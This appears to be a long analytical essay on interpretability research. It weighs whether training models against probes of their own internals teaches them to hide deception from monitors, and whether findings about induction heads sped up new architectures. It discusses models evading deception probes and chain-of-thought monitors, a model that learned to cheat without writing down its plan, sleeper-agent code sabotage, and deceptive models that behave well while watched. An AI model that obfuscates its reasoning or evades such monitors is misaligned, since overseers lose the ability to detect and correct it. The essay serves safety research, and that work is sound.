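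The tools are also needed more than before. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than an earlier model's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, people checking a model will depend more on its activations. Published tools can help them only if they also have access to the model, and for closed models the company decides who gets it. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to what its employees have.

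## The dispute over training models on their own internal signals

If a probe can detect signs of deception in a model's activations, a developer can run it on the finished model and investigate anything it flags. The developer could also use the probe during training and penalise the model whenever it flags deception. This might remove the deception instead of only reporting it, but many people in AI safety expect it to teach the model to deceive in ways the probe misses. The dispute intensified in February 2026, when Goodfire announced that it wanted to guide training with interpretability.

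### How a penalty can hide deception

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

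Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025): developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or what their tools reveal about the process. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) calls the problem an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

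Mowshowitz was writing about an experiment in which OpenAI penalised a model when its chain of thought contained a plan to cheat. The model eventually cheated without writing the plan down. Chain of thought is text, so the experiment can't establish what happens when models are trained against probes, but Mowshowitz's rule covers both.

Some invented numbers show how the selection works. Suppose a model answers honestly 90% of the time, deceives and is caught by the detector 9% of the time, and deceives undetected 1% of the time. Honest answers earn an average reward of 0.6, because honest attempts at hard tasks often fail. Caught deception earns 0 and undetected deception earns 1.

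Training makes well-rewarded answers more common. A simple model of this multiplies each answer's share by e^(5 × reward), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The 5 represents the strength of the training.

- Honest answers: 0.90 × e³ ≈ 18.08
- Caught deception: 0.09 × e⁰ = 0.09
- Undetected deception: 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48

After rescaling, about 92% of answers are honest, 0.5% are deceptive and caught, and 7.6% are deceptive and undetected. Alarms have fallen about twentyfold, but deception has fallen only from 10% to 8%, so a developer who watched only the alarms would think the problem was almost solved.

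The same formula gives the results for some other cases:

| Invented case | Honest | Caught | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| No penalty, so all deception earns 1 | 55% | 41% | 4.5% |
| Penalty, honesty earns 0.6 | 92% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| The same penalty, but training pushes twice as hard | 62% | 0.02% | 38% |
| Penalty, honesty earns 1 | 99% | 0.07% | 1.1% |

The penalty does reduce deception, which would have reached 45% without it. But without the penalty, the alarm would have gone off on 41% of answers, and the developer would have known something was badly wrong. When training pushes twice as hard, more than a third of answers are deceptive and the alarm hardly ever goes off. In OpenAI's experiment, too, the penalty helped at first and hidden cheating appeared later.

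Mowshowitz thinks the rule is harder to follow than it looks. If a developer uses a detector only to find training tasks that allow cheating, and then repairs those tasks, the cheats that remain are those the detector missed, and later training may still favour them. OpenAI's researchers raised this possibility too, although they had found no evidence of it. On this view, any use of a detector that affects later training creates some selection pressure, and the practical problem is to keep it small.

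### Why one test should stay out of training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has a narrower objection. He wants developers to keep interpretability as a held-out test of alignment, one they never train on, so that they can trust its readings. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 post by a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, takes its "red line" from him. Under this rule, developers can train on various imperfect measures of good behaviour, as long as they keep some other measure in reserve and don't train on anything remotely similar to it.

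In a comment on an essay by Neel Nanda, Bronson Schoen argued that internals are the obvious thing to keep out of training. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its chain of thought, and can look at its internals if the chain of thought becomes misleading. If the internals become misleading too, there is no deeper signal to check. When a developer trains on internals and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, it may just have moved to where the detector can't detect it.

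The April 2026 post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a simple calculation that Matt MacDermott has used to argue that testing a model with a detector is very different from training against the detector. Suppose 90% of the training methods a developer might try produce a misaligned model, and a detector passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Suppose also that a model can easily learn to get around the detector.

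If the developer trains against this detector, almost every model learns to pass, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer instead trains without the detector, discards any model that fails and tries another method, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This is because 9% of all the models are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass.

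That is a big improvement, but it's expensive. Only 18% of the models pass, so the developer would on average discard between four and five models for each one kept. A 50% chance of alignment also wouldn't be good enough for a dangerous system. The calculation is a good reason to protect the detector, but the developer would still need better detectors or training methods.

Nanda doubts that "internals" should count as a single test. If training defeats a simple probe, a more complex probe might still work, as might a probe for a different concept or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). He also thinks it's unsettled whether interpretability is useful as a test, because he doesn't yet trust any lie detector. If it isn't useful, keeping it out of training would achieve little.

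It therefore matters a lot whether different detectors fail together. The July post describes two ways this could happen. Training against one detector might make another less accurate, or the two might have shared blind spots from the start. In the second case, even a detector that developers had carefully kept out of training would miss the deception that training had favoured.

Schoen also expects that, in the meantime, companies will adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, and he thinks this is the wrong burden of proof. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily show obfuscation if it happened, and that finding out how dangerous these methods are should be a high priority. He added that to rule a method out, researchers would have to show obfuscation and also show either that the method failed to fix the behaviour or that the detector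 it broke was an important one.

### When honesty is easier than evasion

Nanda's essay, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), defends research on training models with signals from their internals. He doesn't know whether doing this with the most advanced models would be good overall. But all training relies on an imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Internals might also reveal what is hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched.

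In *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a March 2026 post, the pseudonymous writer williawa calls training models on their own internal signals "dangerous territory" but considers it the most promising route to alignment. Williawa argues that editing a model's goals directly would be better but is much harder than finding a direction in the activations that indicates cheating. Williawa therefore expects developers to use such signals in training.

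Nanda's main technical argument is that if a model can do well on a task by behaving as intended, a training signal only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn. Nanda calls this "a much lower bar" than the one for tasks where the model can do well only by defeating the signal. In those tasks, training will keep pushing the model to defeat the signal, so the signal has to be very robust.

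In the last row of the table, honest answers earn as much as undetected deception, so training no longer favours deception over honesty. About 99% of answers end up honest, and undetected deception stays near 1%. Total deception falls from 10% to 1.2% with the same detector.

Even here, the detector has lost most of its usefulness for catching deception. It caught nine in ten deceptive answers before training and now catches about one in seventeen of those that remain. Nanda's claim that the training worked is therefore compatible with Kokotajlo's claim that the developer now needs a different test to confirm it.

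Developers may also find it hard to know in advance whether honesty will get as much reward as evasion. They most want help with tasks where cheating is easier than doing the work, and honesty is likely to get less reward on those tasks. Making the tasks harder to cheat on could make honesty more likely to get as much reward, but developers would have to find the loopholes first.

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, has a similar principle of not fighting gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights to reduce its error. Goodfire illustrates it with a model that learns from arithmetic solutions written in pirate-speak. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time.

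A developer could use a sparse autoencoder to find the features related to pirates and remove their directions from each update to the weights. McGrath says this fails because the training text is full of pirate-speak, so the model still reduces its error by learning to produce it, and finds another way to represent it. He says there are algorithms that let a model learn the arithmetic without the pirate-speak, though the essay doesn't explain how they work.

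A published technique called preventative steering gives some idea of how this could be done. Researchers add the direction for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training. The model already shows the trait while it is learning, so its weights need to change less in that direction to fit the training data. When the researchers stop adding the direction, the trait should mostly go away. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, gives this technique as an example of working with gradient descent.

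### Four ways to use internals in training

People on both sides often talk about "training on interpretability" as if it were one method. Nanda lists four, and they carry different risks.

- The developer can include the probe's score in the error that training reduces, and calculate how every weight should change to improve that score.
- The developer can use the score only as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.
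- The developer can steer the model's activations during training.
- The developer can use any of these methods and retrain the probe regularly as the model changes.

Almost everyone distrusts sending gradients through the probe. The gradient specifies exactly how to move the model's activations away from the direction the probe reads, and moving them is usually much easier than removing the behaviour. The model can keep the same information in a slightly different direction, where its later layers can still use it. McGrath calls the method an "extremely bad idea", so Goodfire agrees with its critics on this point.

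Using the score only as a reward gives the model much less information. The July post cites a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues that, in standard reinforcement learning for language models, no gradient passes through the probe. The reward makes whole answers more or less likely, which is the kind of selection the table describes, but it doesn't directly teach the model to write the same answer with different activations.

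The model can still evade the probe. It might learn to justify its cheating in language that the probe classifies as honest, or its activations might shift as its behaviour changes. Goodfire addresses the shifting activations by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text written by the model being trained, and the probe measures the copy's activations, so the model being trained can't improve its score by changing its own activations. It can still learn to write text that produces misleading activations in the copy. In Goodfire's experiments on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), the model hallucinated less and the probe kept working.

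Some critics worry more about adding a probe's score to the reward than about training on gradients through the probe. One reply to Nanda argued that gradients will probably defeat only that probe, but a model that learns from rewards might find ways of thinking that escape many probes at once. Nanda would rather settle this by experiment. The reward method is also the easiest to adopt. Nanda first suggested that using internals would be a "massive pain" for leading companies, but another participant estimated that adding the score would take a few days. Nanda conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying.

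Steering during training worries people who doubt that researchers can identify everything a model is learning. In *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, an online discussion that Satya Benson started in February 2026, one commenter argued that choosing which parts of an update to keep would be safe only if researchers could interpret all the parts correctly, because otherwise the pressure would move into the parts they don't understand. This objection is strongest when the training data reward the unwanted behaviour. Nanda reports that removing unwanted concepts during training worked to some extent when the model could learn something acceptable instead.

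Nanda is more worried about regularly retraining the probe than about keeping it fixed. If the probe stays fixed, the model may learn to evade it but still represent deception in a way that a new probe could detect after training. If developers retrain the probe every 100 steps, each new version blocks the model's latest way of evading detection. The model may end up with representations that are hard to probe at all, which could break other interpretability tools too. Nanda says retraining would probably also make the method more effective, so developers will be tempted to do it.

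One commenter disagreed, arguing that a model that had evaded a simple probe by moving deception to a new direction would probably do the same again, so another retraining would be no riskier than the first. Nanda replied that each round adds pressure on the model to become harder to probe in general. The same commenter suggested recalculating the probe at every training step, with gradients that account for how the probe itself would move. Changing direction would then not evade the probe, because the probe would follow. The commenter admitted that the model might still learn a more complicated representation that a simple probe can't read.

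### Byrnes's separation of beliefs and desires

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are right about language models. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he argues that a different kind of AI might avoid the problem. He starts from human compassion. People feel bad when they merely believe that a faraway friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read the person's beliefs and turn them into a reward. But people don't usually avoid this feeling by losing the ability to recognise suffering.

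Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. Beliefs change when they predict the world badly. Desires are scores the brain attaches to thoughts and plans, and rewards change those scores. In a simplified version, a list of numbers *b* represents a plan in the belief system, and the desire system gives that plan the score *w*·*b*. A reward can change the weights *w*, but it can't directly change how the belief system represents the plan.

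An AI with this design could have a detector that reads its beliefs and helps set its rewards. The rewards would change what the AI wants, but they wouldn't directly push its beliefs into a form the detector can't read, so, as Byrnes puts it, "the loop doesn't close". Language models don't have this separation between beliefs and desires, because the same training changes all their weights together.

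In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes considered an AI that already has two plans for deceiving people, only one of which sets off the detector. If the AI happens to try the other plan and gets rewarded, it will use that plan more often. It might also learn to avoid the detector gradually, if plans that partly avoid it earn slightly more reward. The same selection occurs in the table, where undetected deception is present from the start and training increases its share.

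Byrnes still thinks the design is much less obviously doomed than training a language model on its internals, because the reward can't directly create a deceptive plan that the belief system doesn't already contain. He thinks this protection is incomplete even in people, who can learn habits that avoid triggering an unpleasant social reaction while fully understanding what someone else feels.

It isn't clear how to build such a system with current methods. One commenter suggested using gradient routing, a technique that restricts which weights a particular training signal can change, so that rewards from a detector would change only the weights responsible for desires. But nobody has shown that a language model has separate weights for desires, or that developers could create them without making the model much worse.

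### The argument over Goodfire

Goodfire's announcement in February 2026 came with $150 million of new investment, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. Kokotajlo objected to what he understood as Goodfire's plan to help leading AI companies train on internals in exchange for money, which could spoil the test that safety researchers were counting on. He said he was not criticizing research in general.

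Nanda doubted that this was the plan. There are only about five such companies, and he thought they could develop the methods themselves. He didn't expect any of them to pay more than $25 million for Goodfire's ideas, and his conversations with Goodfire suggested that its main business was something else. Another participant still couldn't see how investors expected to earn back more than $1.2 billion unless Goodfire helped train leading models.

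In the March interview, McGrath said developers shouldn't use these techniques on leading models yet, because some companies plan to use interpretability as a test and he didn't want to disrupt that. He first wanted to see auditing exercises showing that people could find problems in a model at least as well as before. Balsam advised against using the techniques to make a model less deceptive, and said there might be some purposes for which nobody should ever use them.

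That caution exposes a weakness in the evidence for Goodfire's method. Researchers can check for hallucinations by having another model search the web, so they can tell whether the probe is still accurate. They usually have no independent check for deception, which is why they want a probe for it. The method's success with hallucinations is encouraging, but obfuscation would be relatively easy to notice in that case.

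McGrath also proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must need little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. Developers might train with sparse autoencoders and test with activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model. McGrath admits that today's most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so they could fail together. He hopes that more flexible tools will be independent enough to avoid this.

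The April post on monitors tentatively favours using several very different detectors in training, ideally so that the easiest way around one would set off another. It also recommends keeping some detectors out of training. When a detector catches bad behaviour, the post suggests describing the problem in general terms and teaching the model a principle that rules it out, instead of just penalising the answer. If a detector catches a model secretly working against its developers, the post says the developers should probably not release it.

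In July Goodfire announced a private test version of Silico, its platform for training language models, and demonstrated it by reproducing the hallucination method. People online quickly accused the company of using the forbidden technique. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire now sells the platform for $1,000 a month. The February argument mostly concerned a few leading companies, but at that price many smaller developers could also try such methods, and they may have fewer people to check for obfuscation.

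The July post was a response to those accusations. Its author thinks the phrase "most forbidden technique" is a useful warning but shouldn't rule out every use of internals, and considers training against probes safer than training against chain-of-thought monitors. After training against a probe, developers can build new ones from different data or at different layers. But if training moves a model's bad reasoning out of its chain of thought, no monitor that reads only the chain of thought can find it. One commenter agreed that giving up one detector can be worthwhile if others still work, but warned that a careless developer could lose all the reliable ones by training on each in turn.

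## Whether findings about internals have made models more capable

Soares and Bushnaq expect research on model internals to make AI more capable before it makes AI safe. Some of those gains in capability may already have happened. In the best-documented case, researchers at Anthropic worked out how language models continue repeated patterns, and other researchers used the discovery to design alternatives to part of the transformer that need less computation.

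### How induction heads work

A transformer moves information between tokens through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. A head compares the current token with every earlier one, scores how relevant each is, and copies information mostly from those with the highest scores.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns. Suppose a story has mentioned Inspector Okafor, and the word "Inspector" comes up again. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token into the token after it, so the activations at "Okafor" record that "Inspector" came just before. The induction head uses this information to attend to "Okafor" and make it more likely as the next word. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

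The team, which included Nanda and Amodei, suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When they switched the heads off in small models, much of the in-context learning disappeared, but for large models they had only correlational evidence.

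*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence for somewhat larger models. The researchers switched off all the induction heads while models predicted artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. This is strong evidence that these models rely on induction heads to predict artificial sequences, but it doesn't establish that models rely mainly on them in ordinary text.

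Olsson and colleagues wanted to understand models well enough to fix safety problems and anticipate new ones, and their paper does not explain how to make a model more capable.

### H3 and Hyena

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. They needed much less computation for long inputs but were worse at language.

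In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why by training tiny models on two artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a special marker appears once within a string of tokens and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the string contains several pairs, and the model has to complete the one that is repeated at the end. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2.

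Attention solved both tasks perfectly. Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), scored 36% and 7% on the first task, and 86% and 78% on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens that are far apart. They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

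Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. SSM_shift is a short memory of the last few tokens, and SSM_diag is a long memory. When the layer reaches the 2 in the example, the short memory holds the previous token, "a", and the first multiplication lets the 2 into the long memory. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication passes the 2 to the output. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks.

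The team then trained models with about 125 million weights on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, which is roughly how uncertain a model is about the next token. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| GSS | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 performed nearly as well as the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 and attention outperformed it. But GSS with two attention layers also outperformed the transformer. H3 led GSS by 3 points without attention and by only 0.2 with it, so the new H3 layer explains little of the hybrid's success.

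Fu and colleagues wrote that the work on induction heads inspired their artificial tasks, and for associative recall they also cited a 2016 paper. They described the layer itself as "loosely inspired by linear attention", an approximation of ordinary attention that needs less computation.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, went further and removed attention altogether. They used a larger set of tasks, "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", to decide which properties of attention a replacement should keep. They chose three: the computation should depend on the input, the number of weights should not grow with the length of the text, and any two tokens should be able to interact at any distance. Their Hyena layer generalizes H3 by alternating long-range filters with multiplications. At 335 million weights, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity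 with 20% less computing.

H3 and Hyena should save much more computation on long texts. For *n* tokens, attention needs about *n*² steps, while H3 and Hyena need about *n* log₂ *n*. At 65,536 tokens, that is about 4.3 billion steps compared with about 1 million, a ratio of roughly 4,000. This ratio ignores how much work each step takes and how well it suits the hardware. Poli and colleagues measured Hyena as about 100 times faster than highly optimised attention at that length, but only twice as fast at about 8,000 tokens.

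### Did any of it last?

In a 2023 online discussion of H3, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan said that, as far as he knew, interpretability had produced no real capability advance, and certainly none that persisted as models grew. He cited the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power usually beat designs that build in human insight. Chan didn't think this made it safe to publish everything, because a single advance could matter a lot.

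Later designers kept parts of H3 and Hyena, though neither replaced the transformer. Gu and Dao introduced the first important successor, Mamba, that December (*Mamba*, 2023). Earlier state space models updated their memory by the same rule for every token, so they couldn't store some tokens and ignore others. Mamba's rule depends on the current token. Gu and Dao motivated this change with two artificial tasks, including the induction head task, and cited Olsson and colleagues. They also simplified H3's design. A Mamba model with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size.

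This influence is fairly direct, although Dao worked on H3, Hyena and Mamba, so it partly reflects one researcher's habits. Gu and Dao also note that their mechanism is related to the gates in older recurrent networks.

The next line of work has more mixed origins. A layer called DeltaNet stores pairs of keys and values in its memory, such as the key "Inspector" and the value "Okafor". Simpler layers keep adding pairs until the pairs interfere with one another. DeltaNet first looks up what the memory holds for a key, then replaces some or all of it. This "delta rule" dates from 1960. Researchers applied it to language models in 2021 and tested it on artificial recall tasks, a year before the paper by Olsson and colleagues.

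Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, made DeltaNet fast enough to train at a larger scale. They took the placement of two attention layers in a hybrid model from H3, along with a "short convolution", which mixes each token's numbers with those of the few tokens before it and generalizes H3's short memory.

The short convolution didn't always help. In models with 340 million weights, it improved DeltaNet's perplexity from 29.08 to 28.24 but worsened the perplexity of GLA, a rival layer, from 28.65 to 29.47. The two attention layers helped more with finding information in real documents. In models with 1.3 billion weights, they raised DeltaNet's score on one such test from 49.5 to 71.0, above the transformer's 66.6.

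Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, then combined the delta rule with a gate that can clear the whole memory:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

S is the memory, *k* is the new key and *v* is its value. The number β sets how much of the old value to replace, and α sets how much of the rest of the memory to keep. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, looking up *k* immediately afterwards returns exactly *v*.

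They were again motivated by the poor recall of layers that need little compute, and they kept the short convolution. But they traced the main ideas to the 1960 rule and to older recurrent networks, and their main text doesn't cite the paper on induction heads, whose influence was indirect by this point.

They also found that success on artificial recall tasks doesn't fully carry over to real text. DeltaNet did better than Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, on the artificial tasks, but averaged 26.2% on six real retrieval tasks, compared with Mamba-2's 29.8%. Gated DeltaNet reached 30.6% and a transformer 37.0%. Hybrids of Gated DeltaNet and attention did best, at 39.0% and 40.1%.

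Companies have since put this branch into their models. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, says that Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet for its linear attention and that the Kimi team's version, which also has a short convolution, refines it. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi Linear* that their hybrid is the first of its kind to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B is also a Gated DeltaNet hybrid.

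Chan's 2023 judgement is no longer quite right, because ideas that researchers developed partly in response to induction heads have survived in models that people use. But those ideas are a small part of the models, and the hybrids still rely on ordinary attention in some layers.

The recall test may have lasted better than any of the layers. *Log-Linear Attention* (2025) uses a harder version, in which a model must answer several queries about the same list of pairs, and describes it as a standard diagnostic. *MDN* (2026) starts its experiments with this test and calls it highly predictive of how well a design will model language. It also describes Kimi's layer as specifically optimised for associative recall.

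### Whether trial and error would have found the same changes

The authors' citations show that the work on induction heads inspired H3, Hyena and Mamba. They don't show that anyone needed it.

There is good evidence that at least one of the components didn't depend on it. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) used an evolutionary search to find better transformers. The search started with copies of a standard transformer, made random changes to their code, and kept the variants that learned best with a fixed amount of computing. It tried about 25,000 candidates, and one of the two most useful changes it found was a short convolution after the query, key and value steps of attention. This is essentially the component that the DeltaNet papers use, and the search found it six months before Olsson and colleagues published.

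The search produced a design that combined a convolution with a few other changes. The design needed about a quarter of the computing to reach the same quality as a standard transformer at 500 million weights, and about a third at 1.9 billion. The search used no theory of what attention heads do, and it didn't explain why the convolution helped.

However, this search would have had trouble finding H3 or Mamba, because it tested candidates on texts of only 64 tokens, where a replacement for attention that uses less compute has almost no advantage. Someone first had to decide that long texts mattered and choose a test that rewarded handling them well. People had good reasons to do this anyway, since attention obviously used a lot of compute. They already knew about the recall problem too, as the earlier work on DeltaNet shows.

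The research on induction heads probably helped most by giving designers a reason to trust a test that takes little compute. Fu and colleagues could train a two-layer model on 5,000 short examples and learn something about whether a design would work for language. To check this properly, they had to train much larger models on 50 billion tokens. Ruling out bad designs early saves a lot of computing, even if the test sometimes favors the wrong design, as with DeltaNet.

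My best guess from this history is that findings about internals modestly sped up progress in capabilities, but nobody has measured the effect. Several groups were already looking for forms of attention that need less compute, and the delta rule, gates and short convolutions all had other origins. I am less sure whether Mamba would have appeared at about the same time without the induction head task.

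The case also counts against Nanda's advice to worry only about results that would directly help someone build a stronger model. By that standard, the paper on induction heads would probably not have caused concern. It affected capabilities indirectly, when other people turned its description of one mechanism into a way of comparing designs. Such effects are hard to predict, as Nanda says, but this one appeared within ten months.

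### Attention sinks and a broader definition of interpretability

Supporters of interpretability sometimes claim that it has influenced capabilities much more than this. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts credits the study of attention, including attention sinks, with "numerous fundamental improvements". An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention despite containing little useful information. Attention heads seem to direct attention to it when no other token is relevant.

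Attention sinks are a promising example because they occur inside the model and don't show in its outputs. But Potts gives no measurements of the improvements, and he says that much of this work was informal analysis, intuition and trial and error, which he still counts as interpretability. By that definition, almost any careful attempt to find out why a network performs badly would be interpretability, and it would be surprising if none had helped.

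Potts gives a clearer example from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace an image classifier's decisions back to its input and used it to find a better classifier. He also mentions positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token is in a text. Researchers studied the weaknesses of the early versions and found replacements that helped make very long inputs possible. In the 2023 discussion of H3, one participant listed better positional encodings among the few built-in structures that had survived the bitter lesson. So people can disagree about whether interpretability deserves the credit even when they agree about which improvements lasted.

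Potts was much less positive about safety, and in August 2025 he still had no example of interpretability playing a meaningful part in making AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody had used a circuit or a feature to find the problem. This somewhat supports Soares's view that capability gains come first. However, the gains so far have been small, and Potts was looking for reasons to think that interpretability improves models.

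### Rewarding a model for using the right features

In the cases so far, people used what they learned about one model to design another. In April 2026, developers posted an experiment online in which they used a model's internals to improve that same model. They wanted Qwen3.5-4B to do better on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at layer 18. It had 40,960 features, of which 128 were active at a time. Using 50 of the model's answers, they picked ten features that were more active in right answers and ten that were more active in wrong ones. A score that added the first ten and subtracted the others had a correlation of 0.54 with correctness on 100 new questions.

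Next, they used this score as a reward in reinforcement learning, on top of the usual reward for a correct final answer. The first version gave the model one feature score per answer, and the last gave it one per token.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Reward for correct answers only, 100 steps | 74% |
| The same, plus a feature score for the whole answer | 76% |
| The same, plus a score from a raw direction in the activations | 65% |
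| Reward for correct answers, plus a feature score for every token, 400 steps | 83% |

The ordinary reward alone raised the model's score from 64% to 74%, which is more than half of the rise to 83%. In the only direct comparison, the features added 2 points, a difference of two answers on a 100-question test, which could easily be chance. The features did seem to speed up learning, since the model reached 74% after 40 steps with them instead of 100.

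The final run also changed several things at once. It scored every token, drew on 7,500 training questions instead of 500, and used a higher learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. The model did not improve in the first 232 of 400 steps, and started to learn only when the developers tripled the learning rate. They report no run with the same questions, learning rate and length but without the feature score, so nobody can tell how much of the last 7 points came from the features.

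The developers mention other limits. They tested one model on one kind of problem and ran the main experiment once, and they asked readers whether the final gain might be noise. On a harder set of maths problems, the model scored 18.2%, close to where it started. They used only 50 prompts to check whether the model had learned to exploit the reward.

The result for the raw direction is probably the most informative. The direction predicted correct answers almost as well as the autoencoder's features, with a correlation of 0.51, but the model did much worse when the developers used it as a reward. They think the direction mixed correctness with other things, such as an answer's length and style, and that training amplified those too. If this result holds up, a better interpretability tool can turn a signal that damages training into one that at least does no harm, and perhaps helps. Goodfire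 used a similar approach to reduce hallucinations, so better tools could also help with safety.

### How automated research changes the calculation

The history of these designs suggests that making them run efficiently was often harder than coming up with them. DeltaNet attracted little attention for about three years because researchers had no fast way to train it on modern chips. Mamba's token-dependent memory ruled out the shortcut that had made earlier state space models fast, so Gu and Dao had to write a new algorithm for graphics chips. Much of the H3 paper is also about making the layer run efficiently.

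If AI agents can do this kind of engineering, companies could exploit a finding about internals sooner and at lower cost. Agents already handle much of the troubleshooting at OpenAI. They could also turn a finding into hundreds of designs, run a recall test that takes little compute on each, and train larger versions of only the best. Using a finding might then require only a good description of it, where it once required an interested research group with months to spare. Published research would become riskier even if the findings were no more powerful than before.

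But agents also make blind search cheaper. The *Primer* search trained each candidate for an average of about 1.1 hours, or roughly 28,000 hours in total. The team had already cut training time more than twentyfold by stopping weak candidates early and training even the best ones for only seven hours instead of a full day. A company that can afford many such searches has less need to understand why a design works, so keeping interpretability findings secret would delay it less.

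Which effect is larger probably depends on the finding. A finding that only suggests another component to try adds little to what a large search could discover. One that provides an accurate test that needs little compute could make every search more efficient, and the work on induction heads was closer to this kind.

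## Whether partial explanations make people trust unsafe models

An interpretability finding can do harm by convincing a developer that an unsafe model is safe, even if the finding is too weak to help anyone build a stronger model. Charbel-Raphaël listed this among the dangers of the field in his 2023 essay. He thought people who study a model's internals, himself included, too easily feel that they are getting guarantees. After spending five hours on the mathematics of induction heads, he felt that he understood far more than he did.

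He also suspected that some safety research mostly makes the big companies' capability work look respectable. He thought people judged interpretability too generously. In 2023 another group found strings of text that made leading chatbots ignore their safeguards, without explaining anything about the models' internals. He thought the safety community would have been far more excited if interpretability researchers had found the same attack.

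### How a partial explanation can look complete

One of the most detailed circuits known at the time describes how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Charbel-Raphaël pointed out that the circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it considers either name at all. A reader could easily miss this gap in a diagram with so many labelled parts.

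A list of a model's features isn't enough to show whether the model is safe. A feature that responds to guns might mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a dangerous object. Features that are harmless individually can also combine into a harmful plan, so a model may be unsafe even if nothing on the list looks alarming.

Even a perfect reading of a model's internals may show nothing wrong if the model hasn't yet met the situation in which it would misbehave. The essay quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, who argued that a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception when someone examines it, just as a robot that cleans a factory doesn't need a plan for the jungle. The model might behave well because it benefits from doing so while people are watching, and work out what to do with power only when it gets some. The same problem arises with the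 model that sabotages code when the year is 2024. In his later review of the essay, Charbel-Raphaël noted that an autoencoder trained only on text that doesn't trigger such behaviour would not find a feature for deception.

He also softened some of his claims in the review. He had opened a 2023 debate with Bushnaq, *Charbel Raphael and Lucius Discuss Interpretability*, by arguing that auditing models for deception in this way was out of reach. He now called that a little too strong and admitted that sparse autoencoders had worked much better than he expected. But he thought auditing for deception was still much simpler without interpretability, and he saw a 70 to 90% chance that he had been right about hype and safety-washing.

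### What a clean reading is worth

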